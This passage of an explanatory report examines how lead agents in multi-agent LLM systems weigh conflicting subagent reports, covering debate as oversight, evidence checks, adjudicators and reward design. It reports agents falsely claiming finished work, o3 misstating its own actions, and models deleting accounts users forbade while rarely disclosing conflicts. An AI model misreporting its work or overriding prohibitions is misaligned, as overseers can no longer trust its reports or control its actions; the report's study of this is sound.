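When only a minority of agents started with the right answer, they usually failed to persuade the group. Across six sets of questions, they changed the group's answer in 5.8% of all discussions and failed to in 13.5%, a success rate of about 30%. By the earlier arithmetic, that is close to the break-even rate if discussion also turns 5% of right votes wrong, although the models and tasks were different. On ethics questions, where there is usually no document to settle the matter, right minorities changed the group's answer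 in 1.9% of discussions and failed to in 28.8%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures overall, and the larger groups overruled right minorities more often.

The same data contain a result in favour of discussion. A wrong starting majority turned into a right final answer in 20.7% of discussions, and the reverse happened in only 3.6%. Agents that were right from the start can account for at most 5.8 of those 20.7 percentage points. In the rest, the group must have found the answer later, through new evidence or by reconsidering. Letting agents retrieve documents had the largest effect of anything Pitre and colleagues tested, cutting the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

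A fluent argument with a false step can sway an agent, just as a majority can. Kaesberg and colleagues found that answers that looked right but contained some incorrect statements could easily mislead a vote. But models do respond to the quality of an argument to some extent. Zhao and colleagues compared right and wrong explanations of equal length, with every mention of the answer removed. In all four combinations of model and test, the right explanation moved the model further towards the right answer than the wrong one did.

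In a related experiment, agents saw three short messages supporting the right answer. Average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 65.5%, but OLMo gained 56 and 58 percentage points on the two tests, while Qwen gained only 14 and 4. A model so easily swayed towards the right answer may be just as easily swayed towards a wrong one. An agent's confidence doesn't show that its answer is right, since Pitre and colleagues found that agents became more confident during discussion even when they were wrong.

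Anthropic tested how well Claude models cope with a source that lies. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could notice that one kept contradicting the others. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy even when the scout lied often, while Sonnet models fell to 62%. A lead agent can therefore detect an unreliable subagent by giving its subagents a few overlapping questions, but only if it remembers which subagent was contradicted and trusts it less afterwards.

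### Can discussion bring out what only one agent knows?

Discussion ought to help most when each agent has facts that the others lack, because a vote can't pass those facts on. Suppose three subagents have all read that version 4.2 encrypts backups, and one of them has also read that encryption requires a key manager missing from the community edition. A vote on whether the community edition encrypts backups would probably go two to one for the wrong answer. In a discussion, the third subagent could change the others' minds by telling them about the key manager.

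Anthropic tested groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all the agents shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that only one agent held favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Their agents either didn't mention their private facts or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

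A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. This favours the usual setup, in which subagents report to a lead agent, over discussion among equals, provided the subagents report their evidence. If they send only their votes, the lead agent misses the facts that only individual subagents know, just as the groups did.

Anthropic points out that this failure and the one with the lying scout call for opposite corrections. An agent that trusts others less will be harder to fool, but it will also be more likely to ignore a lone colleague who is right. The lead agent has to judge whether a particular report deserves trust, and it needs to see the evidence to do that.

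Mixing different models can also bring in something new, although different models often share errors too. Tillmann reports that in some studies mixing models was the main source of improvement. Pitre and colleagues found that groups built on one model had fewer communication failures but more trouble recovering from errors, which they attribute to shared blind spots. Zhao and colleagues instead made varied agents from one model by adding small random changes to its weights, then selected agents whose right answers covered different questions. In repeated runs, this improved on plain discussion by 1 to 2 points.

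### Two advocates before a judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems defend opposing answers in turn while a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system is rewarded only for winning. The method was meant for questions too hard for the judge to answer alone, and it rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

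An advocate can't give in to the majority, because it has to defend one answer to the end. If one of the two answers is right, the judge will hear a case for it. The judge also doesn't have to count votes.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. After hearing a debate, language model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. With neither the debate nor the story, they were right 48% and 60% of the time. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found a similar benefit on reading tasks where only the debaters had the text. On other tasks, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. The models in both studies are now well out of date.

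A lead agent is in much the same position as those judges, because its subagents have read documents that it hasn't. It could tell A to argue that the community edition of 4.2 encrypts backups and B to argue that it doesn't, and require both to quote their sources. But one of them will be defending a false claim, and if neither has found a page about that edition and version, the lead agent will be choosing between two arguments based on the wrong documents. Its instructions should therefore let it conclude that neither side has shown its answer to be true. Unlike the judges in the reading tests, the lead agent can also open the documents itself.

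## How can evidence settle a disagreement that decides the outcome?

The lead agent can't investigate every disagreement, because opening documents, running tests and sending out more subagents all take time and tokens. It needs a way to tell which disagreements matter and how much effort each deserves.

### Which facts are decisive?

A fact is decisive if changing it would change what the lead agent does or tells the user. The lead agent can test this by writing down what it would do if subagent A were right and what it would do if subagent B were. If the subagents disagree about whether version 4.2 came out in March or April, the company does the same thing either way, so the lead agent can report the date as uncertain or leave it out. But if they disagree about whether the edition the company plans to install encrypts backups, the answer determines whether the company moves its payments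 service.

Whether a fact is decisive also depends on what else the lead agent has found. Once it finds that the new database is too slow for the company's volume of payments, the backups stop mattering, because the company will stay with its current database anyway. When a decision has several requirements, the lead agent should therefore start with one that is easy to check and likely to fail.

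### How much is a check worth?

Suppose the lead agent thinks it 60% likely that the database supports encrypted backups. Moving gains the company 100 if it does and loses 300 if it doesn't, and staying yields 0. The expected value of moving is

0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 300 = −60

so without a check the company should stay. A perfect check would let it move whenever the database supports encrypted backups and stay otherwise, which has an expected value of

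0.60 × 100 + 0.40 × 0 = 60

The check is therefore worth up to 60. If it costs more, including any delay, the company is better off staying without checking.

At these stakes, the company should expect to gain from moving only if support is more than 75% likely. The threshold would be 90% if the loss were nine times the gain, as assumed earlier. A perfect check is worth the most, 75, when the likelihood of support is at the 75% threshold. If support is only 10% likely, the check is worth 10, because it will seldom reveal a gain. If support is 95% likely, the company would move without checking, and the check is worth 15 because it removes a 5% chance of losing 300.

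Real checks make mistakes. Let s be the probability that a check returns "yes" when the database supports encrypted backups, and f the probability that it returns "yes" when the database doesn't. If the company moves only after a "yes", the check is worth 60s − 120f:

| Check | s | f | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0 | 60 |
| Right 90% of the time in both cases | 0.90 | 0.10 | 42 |
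| Right 70% of the time in both cases | 0.70 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Sometimes misses support, never gives a false "yes" | 0.70 | 0 | 42 |
| Never misses support, sometimes gives a false "yes" | 1.00 | 0.30 | 24 |

One more opinion from a subagent that is right 70% of the time is worth very little here. At two-thirds accuracy, it is worth nothing, because a "yes" raises the probability of support only to 75%, where moving and staying are equally good.

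*VeriHarness* (2026), a system for verifying the results of long tasks, uses a different rule to choose between checks. Its resolver, an agent that handles disagreements, prefers the check with the largest expected information gain:

Gain = E[H(before) − H(after)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 bit when the odds are even and 0 when the answer is certain. The resolver only estimates the gain roughly. This rule helps it avoid checks that would come out the same whichever claim is true, but it ignores what mistakes cost. In the last two rows of the table, the check that sometimes gives a false "yes" removes slightly more uncertainty (0.50 bits versus 0.45) but is worth much less to the company. When a false "yes" is the more expensive mistake, the lead agent should choose the check least likely to produce one.

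### Four methods, from strongest to weakest

| Method | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Run a test | A trial copy, permission to use it, and perhaps an hour | The test uses the wrong edition or settings. |
| Read the primary source | A few tool calls | The document is wrong, covers another version or leaves the point out. |
| Send a new subagent that knows neither answer | Another investigation | It finds the same misleading pages. |
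| Have an adjudicator compare the evidence | One or a few model calls | The reports don't contain the answer, or the adjudicator prefers the better-written argument. |

A primary source, such as a vendor's manual for its own product, is written by someone who knows the fact first-hand. The methods are in this order because each adds a step between the lead agent and the fact. A test result comes directly from the database. A manual is reliable only if the vendor described the database correctly, and a new subagent also has to find the right page and read it properly. An adjudicator that only compares the reports adds no evidence.

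The order is different for facts about rules and promises. A test can show that the software encrypts a backup, but not whether the licence permits commercial use or whether the vendor will keep the feature next year. For those questions, the lead agent has to read the licence or ask the vendor.

*SEPM* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, has a similar ranking built into its software. The state of the environment, or an official record of it, ranks first, followed by a tool's observation, then a verified artifact such as a file, and last an agent's inference, which can't establish a fact about the outside world by itself. The software uses the highest-ranking evidence it has. If two observations rank equally, it takes the newer one when they come from the same source and calls for a fresh observation when they don't. It ignores evidence with confidence below 0.70, but never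 uses confidence to choose between contradictory values. So A's 0.85 would not beat B's 0.70, and the system would look again. The cutoff is harder to defend, because overconfident agents will pass it easily.

Before choosing a method, the lead agent should trace each answer back to its source. *VeriHarness* does this for every disputed value, then discards any value that the new evidence contradicts. This sometimes rules out every answer. For example, if A gives the licence fee as $400 and B as $520, the vendor's price list may show that both are wrong. The resolver then records a new value if the evidence establishes one, and otherwise leaves the claim open. A lead agent that only asks which subagent is right can't reach either result.

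### Should the new subagent see the earlier reports?

Giving a new subagent both reports would save it from repeating searches and show it exactly what is in dispute. But it would see two answers before any evidence, and agents that read each other's answers often abandon correct ones.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tested something close to the informed version. A model solved each problem again, apparently after reading all the earlier agents' reasoning, since its input was about as long as that of a judge that had read it. On school mathematics problems, the model was right 76.9% of the time when most agents were right, and 34.7% of the time when most were wrong but at least one was right. The wrong majority may have misled it, or the problems most agents got wrong may have been harder. The study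 didn't include a solver that saw only the problem, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

Until someone runs that comparison, the lead agent can work in two stages. It should first give the new subagent the exact question without A's and B's answers or confidence figures. The brief should also list the pages A and B used so that the new subagent can start elsewhere, unless the lead agent suspects that A or B misread a page and wants it reread. After the new subagent reports and the software saves its answer, the lead agent can show it the earlier evidence and ask what explains the difference.

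### Comparing the evidence where the reasoning divides

An adjudicator that reads several long arguments from start to finish can easily miss the one step that separates them. Yang and colleagues built AgentAuditor to find that step:

1. The software splits each agent's reasoning into short steps, each intended to contain one fact, calculation or inference.
2. It arranges the steps in a tree. It converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with the steps already at that point in the tree. If one is similar enough, the software merges the two. Otherwise it starts a new branch.
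3. It walks down the tree from the beginning and stops wherever the path divides. Yang and colleagues call such a place a critical divergence point.
4. There it assembles a packet with the steps all the branches share, the next few steps of each branch, and the number of agents behind each.
5. A model called the auditor chooses a branch. It looks for false facts and calculations, steps that don't follow, ignored conditions in the question, unsupported assumptions and padding. Its instructions tell it to judge the quality of the reasoning, not its popularity.
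6. The software follows the chosen branch to the next divergence, and so on until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches open, in case an early choice was wrong, and compare their answers at the end.

In one example, three agents calculate how many pizzas Kate needs for six friends. Each friend eats six slices of cheese pizza, which has 12 slices to a pie, and four slices of pepperoni, which has 8. One agent adds the cheese and pepperoni slices together, although the pies have different numbers of slices. Another counts Kate as a seventh eater, although the problem gives only what her friends eat. The third calculates each kind separately and gets three pies of each. Each mistake is easy to see at the step where the agent makes it, and the auditor rejects the first two agents' branches.

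The results most relevant to a lead agent come from two sets of factual questions: MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts from supplied passages, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. Three agents answered each question, and the table covers only contested questions, on which they didn't all agree. An override is any choice that differs from the majority vote.

| Method | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: overrides that were right | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: overrides that were right |
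|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24.6% | | 44.0% | |
| Plain model judge | 25.7% | 21.9% | 41.5% | 29.8% |
| AgentAuditor, untrained | 28.8% | 21.0% | 46.1% | 28.4% |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 31.9% | 25.8% | 50.7% | 38.8% |

The trained auditor beat the vote even though most of its overrides were wrong, because many of them replaced one wrong answer with another. It overrode the vote on about 50 of every 100 contested MuSiQue questions. The figures imply that about 13 of these overrides corrected a wrong answer, 6 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the other 31 or so did not affect accuracy. On TriviaQA, the plain judge corrected about 14 wrong answers per 100 contested questions, more than the trained auditor's 10, but it also replaced about 16 right ones. Looking at the point of divergence therefore seems to help mainly by stopping the adjudicator from rejecting right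 answers.

AgentAuditor also used fewer tokens than the plain judge, averaging 973 per question across tasks compared with 1,762, because it didn't have to read all the reasoning.

These gains are modest and were measured on small models from 2024. A more basic limit is that an adjudicator can only choose among the answers it receives. When the majority vote was wrong, none of the three agents had the right answer in 83.1% of cases on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA.

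The lead agent is in the same position with A and B. Neither read about the community edition of 4.2, so comparing their reports further can't show whether that edition encrypts backups.

### Gathering evidence one comparison at a time

ORBITER, the delivery system whose disagreement report came up earlier, adds a search for evidence to this kind of comparison. Li and colleagues built it to predict which order a courier will collect next. Nine fixed prediction methods, from simple distance rules to neural networks, rank the available orders. A language model then works through the leading candidates:

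1. It treats each candidate as a claim that this order should come next. Every claim starts as untested.
2. It picks one unresolved comparison between a candidate and a rival. Before calling a tool, it must state which result would change the comparison.
3. The software accepts the result only if it concerns the candidate, has a traceable source and uses nothing from after the moment of decision.
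4. The result changes the status of the claim to supported, contradicted or, if there is evidence on both sides, contested.
5. The model chooses its next comparison according to what is still unresolved, or submits a decision.
6. A separate critic reads the decision and the evidence. It can approve, reject or ask for another check, but can't propose a candidate of its own. It may approve only if the decision has supporting evidence and deals with the strongest rival.

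In one case from Shanghai, a courier had 18 orders to choose from. Six of the nine methods put Order 1 first because its deadline was 8 minutes away. Two preferred Order 2, which was closer and had several other orders nearby. The model confirmed that Order 1 was urgent and that Order 2 was in a denser group of orders, then checked whether the courier could collect Order 2 first and still be on time. The detour was about 13 metres, and the courier would reach Order 1 in under four minutes. The model chose Order 2, as the courier had.

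The six methods were right about the deadline but wrong to infer that Order 1 had to come first. The model settled the disagreement by testing that inference, which a vote or another check of the deadline would not have done. The lead agent can do the same by running a check only if it can first name a result that would change its conclusion.

Across four Chinese cities, ORBITER predicted the courier's choice 54.8% of the time on average. Li and colleagues report a 9.2% improvement, which is relative to the best single method's average of 50.1%. The gain was 4.6 percentage points, or 3.1 points when ORBITER is compared with the best method in each city. The accuracy figures for individual cities are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 decisions per city, so chance could account for some of the gain.

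Li and colleagues also tested ORBITER with one part removed or replaced at a time. Without the nine prediction methods, accuracy fell by 38%. Replacing the language model's reasoning with a weighted combination of the methods' scores lowered accuracy by 6.1%, and replacing the loop with a single-pass decision lowered it by 4.1%, or about 2 percentage points. Removing the critic lowered the accuracy and ranking scores by about 1% on average. Good candidates mattered far more than careful adjudication, which fits what Yang and colleagues found. ORBITER predicts a courier's choice, which may be a bad one, so its results don't show how often the loop would establish a disputed fact.

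### Which source do models prefer?

If the lead agent doesn't check, it must choose between the sources some other way. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, studied how seven small open models make that choice. The models had to predict whether a risk level would be high or low from a series of numbers and a written summary that pointed to opposite answers.

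When the sources covered different periods, the newer one was always right, and the models followed it fairly consistently. They did worse when the periods were the same but one source was visibly unreliable, with half the numbers missing or a note warning that the observations were incomplete or corrupted. In another version, the prompt included a wrong forecast from a tool that had supposedly analysed the same observations. The Qwen3 and Gemma models were especially easy to mislead, and their accuracy often fell almost to zero when the observations came before the forecast. In general, the source that came later in the prompt had more influence.

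A subagent's report is like that forecast because it is another system's conclusion from evidence the lead agent could examine itself. The preference for newer sources could also mislead a lead agent into siding with A. The researchers designed the study so that the newer source was always right. They also used artificial data and models with at most 14 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently.

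Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, found less regular preferences. Across 52 scenarios and 1,383 runs, three open models received a saved note about the user and a developer's instruction file that contradicted it. For example, the note gave an old server address and the file a new one. With the note placed last, the share of runs that followed the file varied with the model and the type of conflict. It ranged from 28% for GPT-OSS-20B to 97% for Llama-3.3-70B, both in conflicts over permission, where the file required an action that the note forbade.

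The order of the sources mattered here too. When Pandey moved the file closer to the task, all three models followed it more often in conflicts over facts and procedures, but not in conflicts over format. The scenarios didn't define either source as correct, so the results measure the models' preferences, not their accuracy.

A lead agent can guard against order effects by giving the adjudicator the same evidence twice, in opposite orders, and treating the claim as unresolved if the verdict changes. Average accuracy can hide these effects. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the branches shown to their trained auditor, its accuracy barely moved, but it changed its decision on 11.9% of MuSiQue questions and 6.1% of TriviaQA questions.

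A written rule about which source takes precedence also helps, but a broad one can do harm. Pandey told the models that the instruction file always took absolute precedence. GPT-OSS-20B then followed the file in 90% of permission conflicts, up from 28%, and so took actions users had forbidden, such as deleting accounts. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, still went against the rule in most conflicts over facts and procedures. A safer rule for the payments company would cover only factual claims about the product, for example by ranking the vendor's documentation above a reseller's. It should never let a newer or more official document override a prohibition.

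### How well do lead agents combine reports?

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests lead agents directly on 400 tasks, such as finding the cause of a software failure, searching the web for many facts and writing long surveys. The lead agent can't use tools or answer by itself, so it has to work through subagents. Besides the results, a language model grades how well the lead agent divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the reports, each from 0 to 100.

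Lead agents consistently received their lowest grades for combining the reports, and weaker models had particular trouble with it. The grading instructions reward a lead agent that settles disagreements by examining the subagents' evidence, and penalise one that trusts a single subagent despite conflicting evidence. But the same grade covers waiting for the relevant reports and merging them into a coherent answer, so *SwarmBench* doesn't show how well lead agents resolve conflicts alone. The grades correlated with a human annotator's at about 0.73. The lead agents included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have overtaken.

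The ban on using tools also prevents a lead agent from looking at the source, which is its best option in a disagreement. Lead agents that can open documents may do better than the ones graded here, if they do open them.

### When should the lead agent stop checking?

The lead agent can also use the value of a check to decide when to stop. If reading the manual raises the probability of support from 60% to 99%, even a perfect further check is worth only 3, which may not justify an hour of testing. The resolver in *VeriHarness* similarly stops when it judges that more checks are unlikely to change the outcome.

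Sometimes the lead agent runs out of useful checks, or of time, before it can settle the decisive fact. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework for dividing large tasks among agents, allows for this. A disputed claim can trigger a focused search or a verification step. The agent in charge then marks its part of the task as resolved or unresolved and attaches references to the evidence. If it reaches a limit before finishing, it returns the findings it can support and identifies the gaps.

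If a claim is still unresolved and the user asked for information, the lead agent should give both conflicting claims with their evidence and explain what would settle the matter. It shouldn't blend them into a vague statement such as "encryption support may vary", which hides that the answer depends on the edition. If the user asked for an action, the lead agent should normally wait until the probability passes the threshold, but it may be able to take a smaller step that it can undo, such as moving a service that holds no real payment data.

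Pandey argues for caution when one source forbids an irreversible action and another demands it, because an agent can take a postponed action later but often can't undo one it has already taken. But waiting can also lead to losses. If the company's present system has a security flaw, staying might be worth −80 instead of 0. Moving, at −60, would then be the better choice even without a check. A perfect check would still be worth 88, more than before, because both options now carry a risk of loss.

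The lead agent should ask a person when that person can find out something the agents can't, for example by logging in to the vendor's support site, or when the disagreement is about authority. If a user's note forbids changing a database without approval and the company's instructions require an automatic change, no test or document about the database can settle which should prevail, so someone with the right to decide has to choose. The question should include the decision at stake, both claims with their evidence, what the agents have already checked, and what will happen if nobody replies.

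Lead agents probably won't ask often enough by themselves. In Pandey's study, the models stopped to ask in only 5.9% of runs, mentioned the conflict while carrying on in another 5.1%, and disclosed nothing in the other 89%. In nearly all the runs where a model acted through a tool, the tool call was its whole response, so it had no chance to explain itself in a later message, but any such explanation would have come after the action. GPT-OSS-20B made almost all the requests for a decision, and it made far fewer once the prompt gave the instruction file absolute precedence. Software that holds back a final answer while a decisive claim is unresolved should therefore block irreversible actions too, and developers should give the lead agent a tool for sending the question to a person.

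### Testing the database

The payments company still needs to know whether the community edition of version 4.2 encrypts backups. The lead agent could begin with the vendor's page comparing the editions, which neither A nor B opened. Suppose the page lists "backup encryption" for every edition but adds that some features need extra components. That makes a test worthwhile, so the lead agent sends a new subagent to run one and leaves A's and B's answers out of the brief.

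1. The subagent installs the community edition of 4.2 on a separate machine. It uses the vendor's ordinary download, because a free trial might unlock paid features.
2. It loads invented payment records, one of which contains an unusual phrase.
3. It makes an ordinary backup, without compression, and searches the file for the phrase. It finds it, which shows that the search works on these files.
4. It makes another backup with the encryption option switched on. The command stops with an error reporting that the key manager is missing.

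The subagent might still have caused the error itself by skipping an installation step, so it runs the same commands on a trial copy of the paid edition of 4.2. This time the backup finishes, and a search of the file doesn't find the phrase. The subagent needs the key to restore the backup, and recovers every record when it uses it. The lead agent then checks the manual for version 4.2 and finds that the vendor supplies the key manager only with the paid edition.

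A was right that version 4.2 can encrypt backups, but only the paid edition can do so. B's "no" is also correct for the community edition of 4.2, although a manual for version 4.1 could not have established that. The lead agent tells the company not to move its payments service to the community edition, and attaches the commands, their output and the passage from the manual. It adds that the paid edition passed the same test, and leaves the company to decide whether that edition is worth its price.

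## Can models be trained to report honestly and to weigh reports well?

The payments company had to test the database because neither subagent had investigated thoroughly enough. Software can expose such gaps, and developers can also try to train subagents to report them and train lead agents to judge when a report needs checking.

Much of this training is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives each attempt a score called the reward. A program then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

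### Why might training reward a false report?

Suppose a subagent has to review 100 files and has read 60. It can read the rest, admit that it stopped at 60, or claim that it read all 100. A grader that sees only the final text can't tell a finished review from a claim of one, so it gives both a score of 1. Finishing may also carry a cost, because some developers reward models for using fewer tokens, as Moonshot AI does according to its *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). If that cost is 0.1, finishing is worth 0.9. Admitting that 40 files went unread makes the report look worse, so it might score 0.5. The false claim earns the most, and training makes it more likely. (It loses this advantage if the grader also looks for defects that only the unread files contain.)

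Smyth and colleagues, who found that agents hid or denied most of the gaps in their file reviews, offer two explanations. One is specification gaming, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to reward. On this account, graders gave high scores to convincing summaries of unfinished work, and the model learned to write them. They cite research in which assertive wording made answers seem more factual to human raters, and training on human ratings made models more convincing without a matching gain in accuracy. They add that when OpenAI's model o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

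The other explanation is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a wrong goal that training never exposed. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, learning only to report completion would have scored just as well as learning to complete the task. The difference would appear later, on a long or tedious task where finishing takes much more effort than claiming to have finished.

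Better graders would help against specification gaming, but for goal misgeneralisation developers would also need longer training tasks, because if the model always finishes its tasks in training, even a better grader will see no false reports to penalise. Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation. A developer could start testing them by searching past training runs for high-scoring reports that contradict their own logs. Finding many would support specification gaming, while finding almost none would favour goal misgeneralisation.

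### What does training for delegation reward?

Three projects have trained models to delegate: SearchSwarm (Lan and colleagues), Agent Swarm (built into Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5), and a smaller experiment in *HERMES* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026). This HERMES is a different system from Nous Research's Hermes.

| System | Whose work training uses | What counts as success | Score for comparison | Score after training |
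|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchSwarm | Lead agent and subagents | A right final answer | 43.4 on BrowseComp (starting model, alone and without context management) | 68.1 |
| Agent Swarm | Lead agent | Mainly a right or good final answer | 60.6 on BrowseComp (same model, alone) | 78.4 |
| HERMES | Lead agent | A right final answer | 16.2 on competition mathematics (untrained, with subagents) | 47.3 |

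Lan and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, training a 30-billion-parameter model to reproduce what agents had written in selected runs. They collected the runs from models working under their delegation rules and kept a lead agent's run only if its final answer was right. They kept subagents' runs only when the lead agent had succeeded, and reduced the number of very short ones. They also removed runs that repeated identical tool calls, misused tools or cited sources that don't exist.

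Only one of those filters, the removal of invented citations, directly concerns honesty. The filters could keep an example in which a subagent read three chapters and claimed to have read forty, if the lead agent still found the right answer, but would drop one in which the subagent admitted the gap and the lead agent then failed. The rise to 68.1 therefore reflects more right answers and doesn't show whether the reports became more honest.

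Lan and colleagues tried to teach the lead agent to check the reports it receives. In some runs, they paired a strong lead agent with a weaker subagent and kept only the lead agent's side for training. They reasoned that unreliable reports would force the lead agent to verify results more rigorously, and that the new model would learn this habit. But they mixed these runs with others, so the headline score doesn't show how much the pairing contributed.

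Moonshot trains the lead agent by reinforcement learning and leaves the subagents unchanged. It points out that a right final answer doesn't prove that every subagent worked soundly, and a wrong one doesn't prove that they all failed. Its reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, scores the outcome of the whole task. The lead agent earns r_parallel for starting subagents, because otherwise it may learn to do everything alone. It earns r_finish when subagents complete their subtasks, because otherwise it could earn r_parallel by starting many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only the outcome counts by the end.

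Since this method doesn't train the subagents, it can't teach them to make false claims, but it can't make them more honest either. The lead agent learns to check their reports only as far as checking improves the outcome. Moonshot also limits the critical steps in a run, counting the lead agent's own steps and those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ)

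Three subagents that take 10, 20 and 30 steps in parallel count as only 30 steps toward the limit. A subagent sent afterwards to check one of their reports adds all its own steps, so the limit discourages late checks that don't change the outcome often enough to justify the extra steps.

Most of Agent Swarm's gain on BrowseComp was available without subagents. Kimi K2.5 working alone scored 74.9 when it could discard its history as its context filled up. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts, subagents raised its score from 72.7 to 79.0 and let it reach a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. But training a lead agent to work in parallel doesn't guarantee that it does so efficiently. When Gao and colleagues compared lead agents, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Outsiders can't easily investigate why, because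 Moonshot has not published enough to reproduce the model's training, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes.

Li, Goswami and colleagues limited a 4-billion-parameter model to contexts of 8,000 tokens, so it had to split long problems across several contexts. The untrained model solved 37.1% of the competition problems alone and 16.2% with subagents. Fine-tuning on successful runs by two stronger models raised the score with subagents to 39.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 47.3%. Extra tokens don't fully explain the trained model's advantage, because the untrained model scored 41.8% alone with 56,000 tokens, the combined limit for a lead agent and its six subagents.

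The reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and everything the lead agent wrote in a run received the same credit. If it accepted a false report but still reached the right answer, training reinforced accepting the report. Even so, the trained lead agent often used its second round of subagents to check the first round's output. Some training problems contained potentially wrong intermediate results, which may have encouraged this.

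That is some evidence that a lead agent can learn to check reports from right and wrong answers alone. But these subagents reasoned about mathematics and didn't read documents, so they couldn't misreport what they had covered. On science questions, the trained model with subagents scored 24.1%, about the same as the untrained model alone (23.6%). Training a model to weigh conflicting answers can also help directly. It improved Yang and colleagues' adjudicator by three to five points on contested questions.

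### Rewarding an admission of failure

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were programming jobs with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. Others needed a tool that OpenAI had disabled or that returned errors. The rest were requests that lacked something essential, such as the image that the user was asking about.

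OpenAI then compared the model with o3, its predecessor:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks: deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools: deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image: deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Questions with no proper answer: share on which the model declined | 44% | 53% |

These are large improvements, but the two models differ in other ways besides this training. The three tests with the largest gains also closely resemble the training tasks. The fourth test, which uses false premises and badly posed questions, is less similar to them. On that test, the model still failed to decline nearly half the time.

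The method works even when the grader sees only the report. OpenAI created the obstacle, so the grader can mark any claim of full success as false. It can't do this when a task is possible but tedious, because the claim might be true. Subagent B in the payments example met both situations. The vendor's support site required a login, which is the kind of obstacle this training covers. B also could have read the other 37 chapters of the manual but didn't. A model trained only on obstacles might report the login but not the unread chapters.

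OpenAI found two more behaviours that it classed as deceptive in a later model, GPT-5.1 Thinking: requesting unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid citations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, another system card, includes both.

In 2025, OpenAI also worked on rewarding models separately for confessions. After answering, the model writes a confession admitting any failures or shortcuts, and a grader scores the confession only for honesty. A subagent could then confess that it had read only 60 of 100 files without lowering the reward for its main report. The grader still needs some way to check what the subagent did, because otherwise a confession that hides failures could score as well as a truthful one. The software would also have to pass the confession to the lead agent, since the main report might still claim a complete review.

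### Rewarding accurate confidence

Scoring only right answers encourages guessing in much the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model, which guessed more often, ranks higher on accuracy alone. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order, giving the newer model 20.70 points per 100 questions and the older one 20.25.

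In general, if a wrong answer costs k points and declining costs nothing, a model that is right with probability p gains by answering when

p − (1 − p)k > 0, or p > k/(1 + k)

With k = 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The larger gpt-5-thinking did not become so cautious. It answered 40% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly and, by the figures in the system card, declined to answer only about 5%.

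A penalty for wrong answers teaches a subagent when to decline, but the lead agent also needs a usable confidence figure. The Brier score can provide a reward for that. If a claim is true with probability π and the subagent states confidence p, its expected Brier score is

(p − π)² + π(1 − π)

The second term doesn't depend on p, so the subagent gets the lowest and therefore best score by stating p = π. Used alone, this reward has a loophole. A subagent can make a claim it knows to be false, give it a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Adding a point for a true claim removes the loophole:

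R = z − (p − z)²

where z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A subagent that states its true probability then earns π² on average, which is 0.36 for a claim that is 60% likely and 0 for one it knows to be false.

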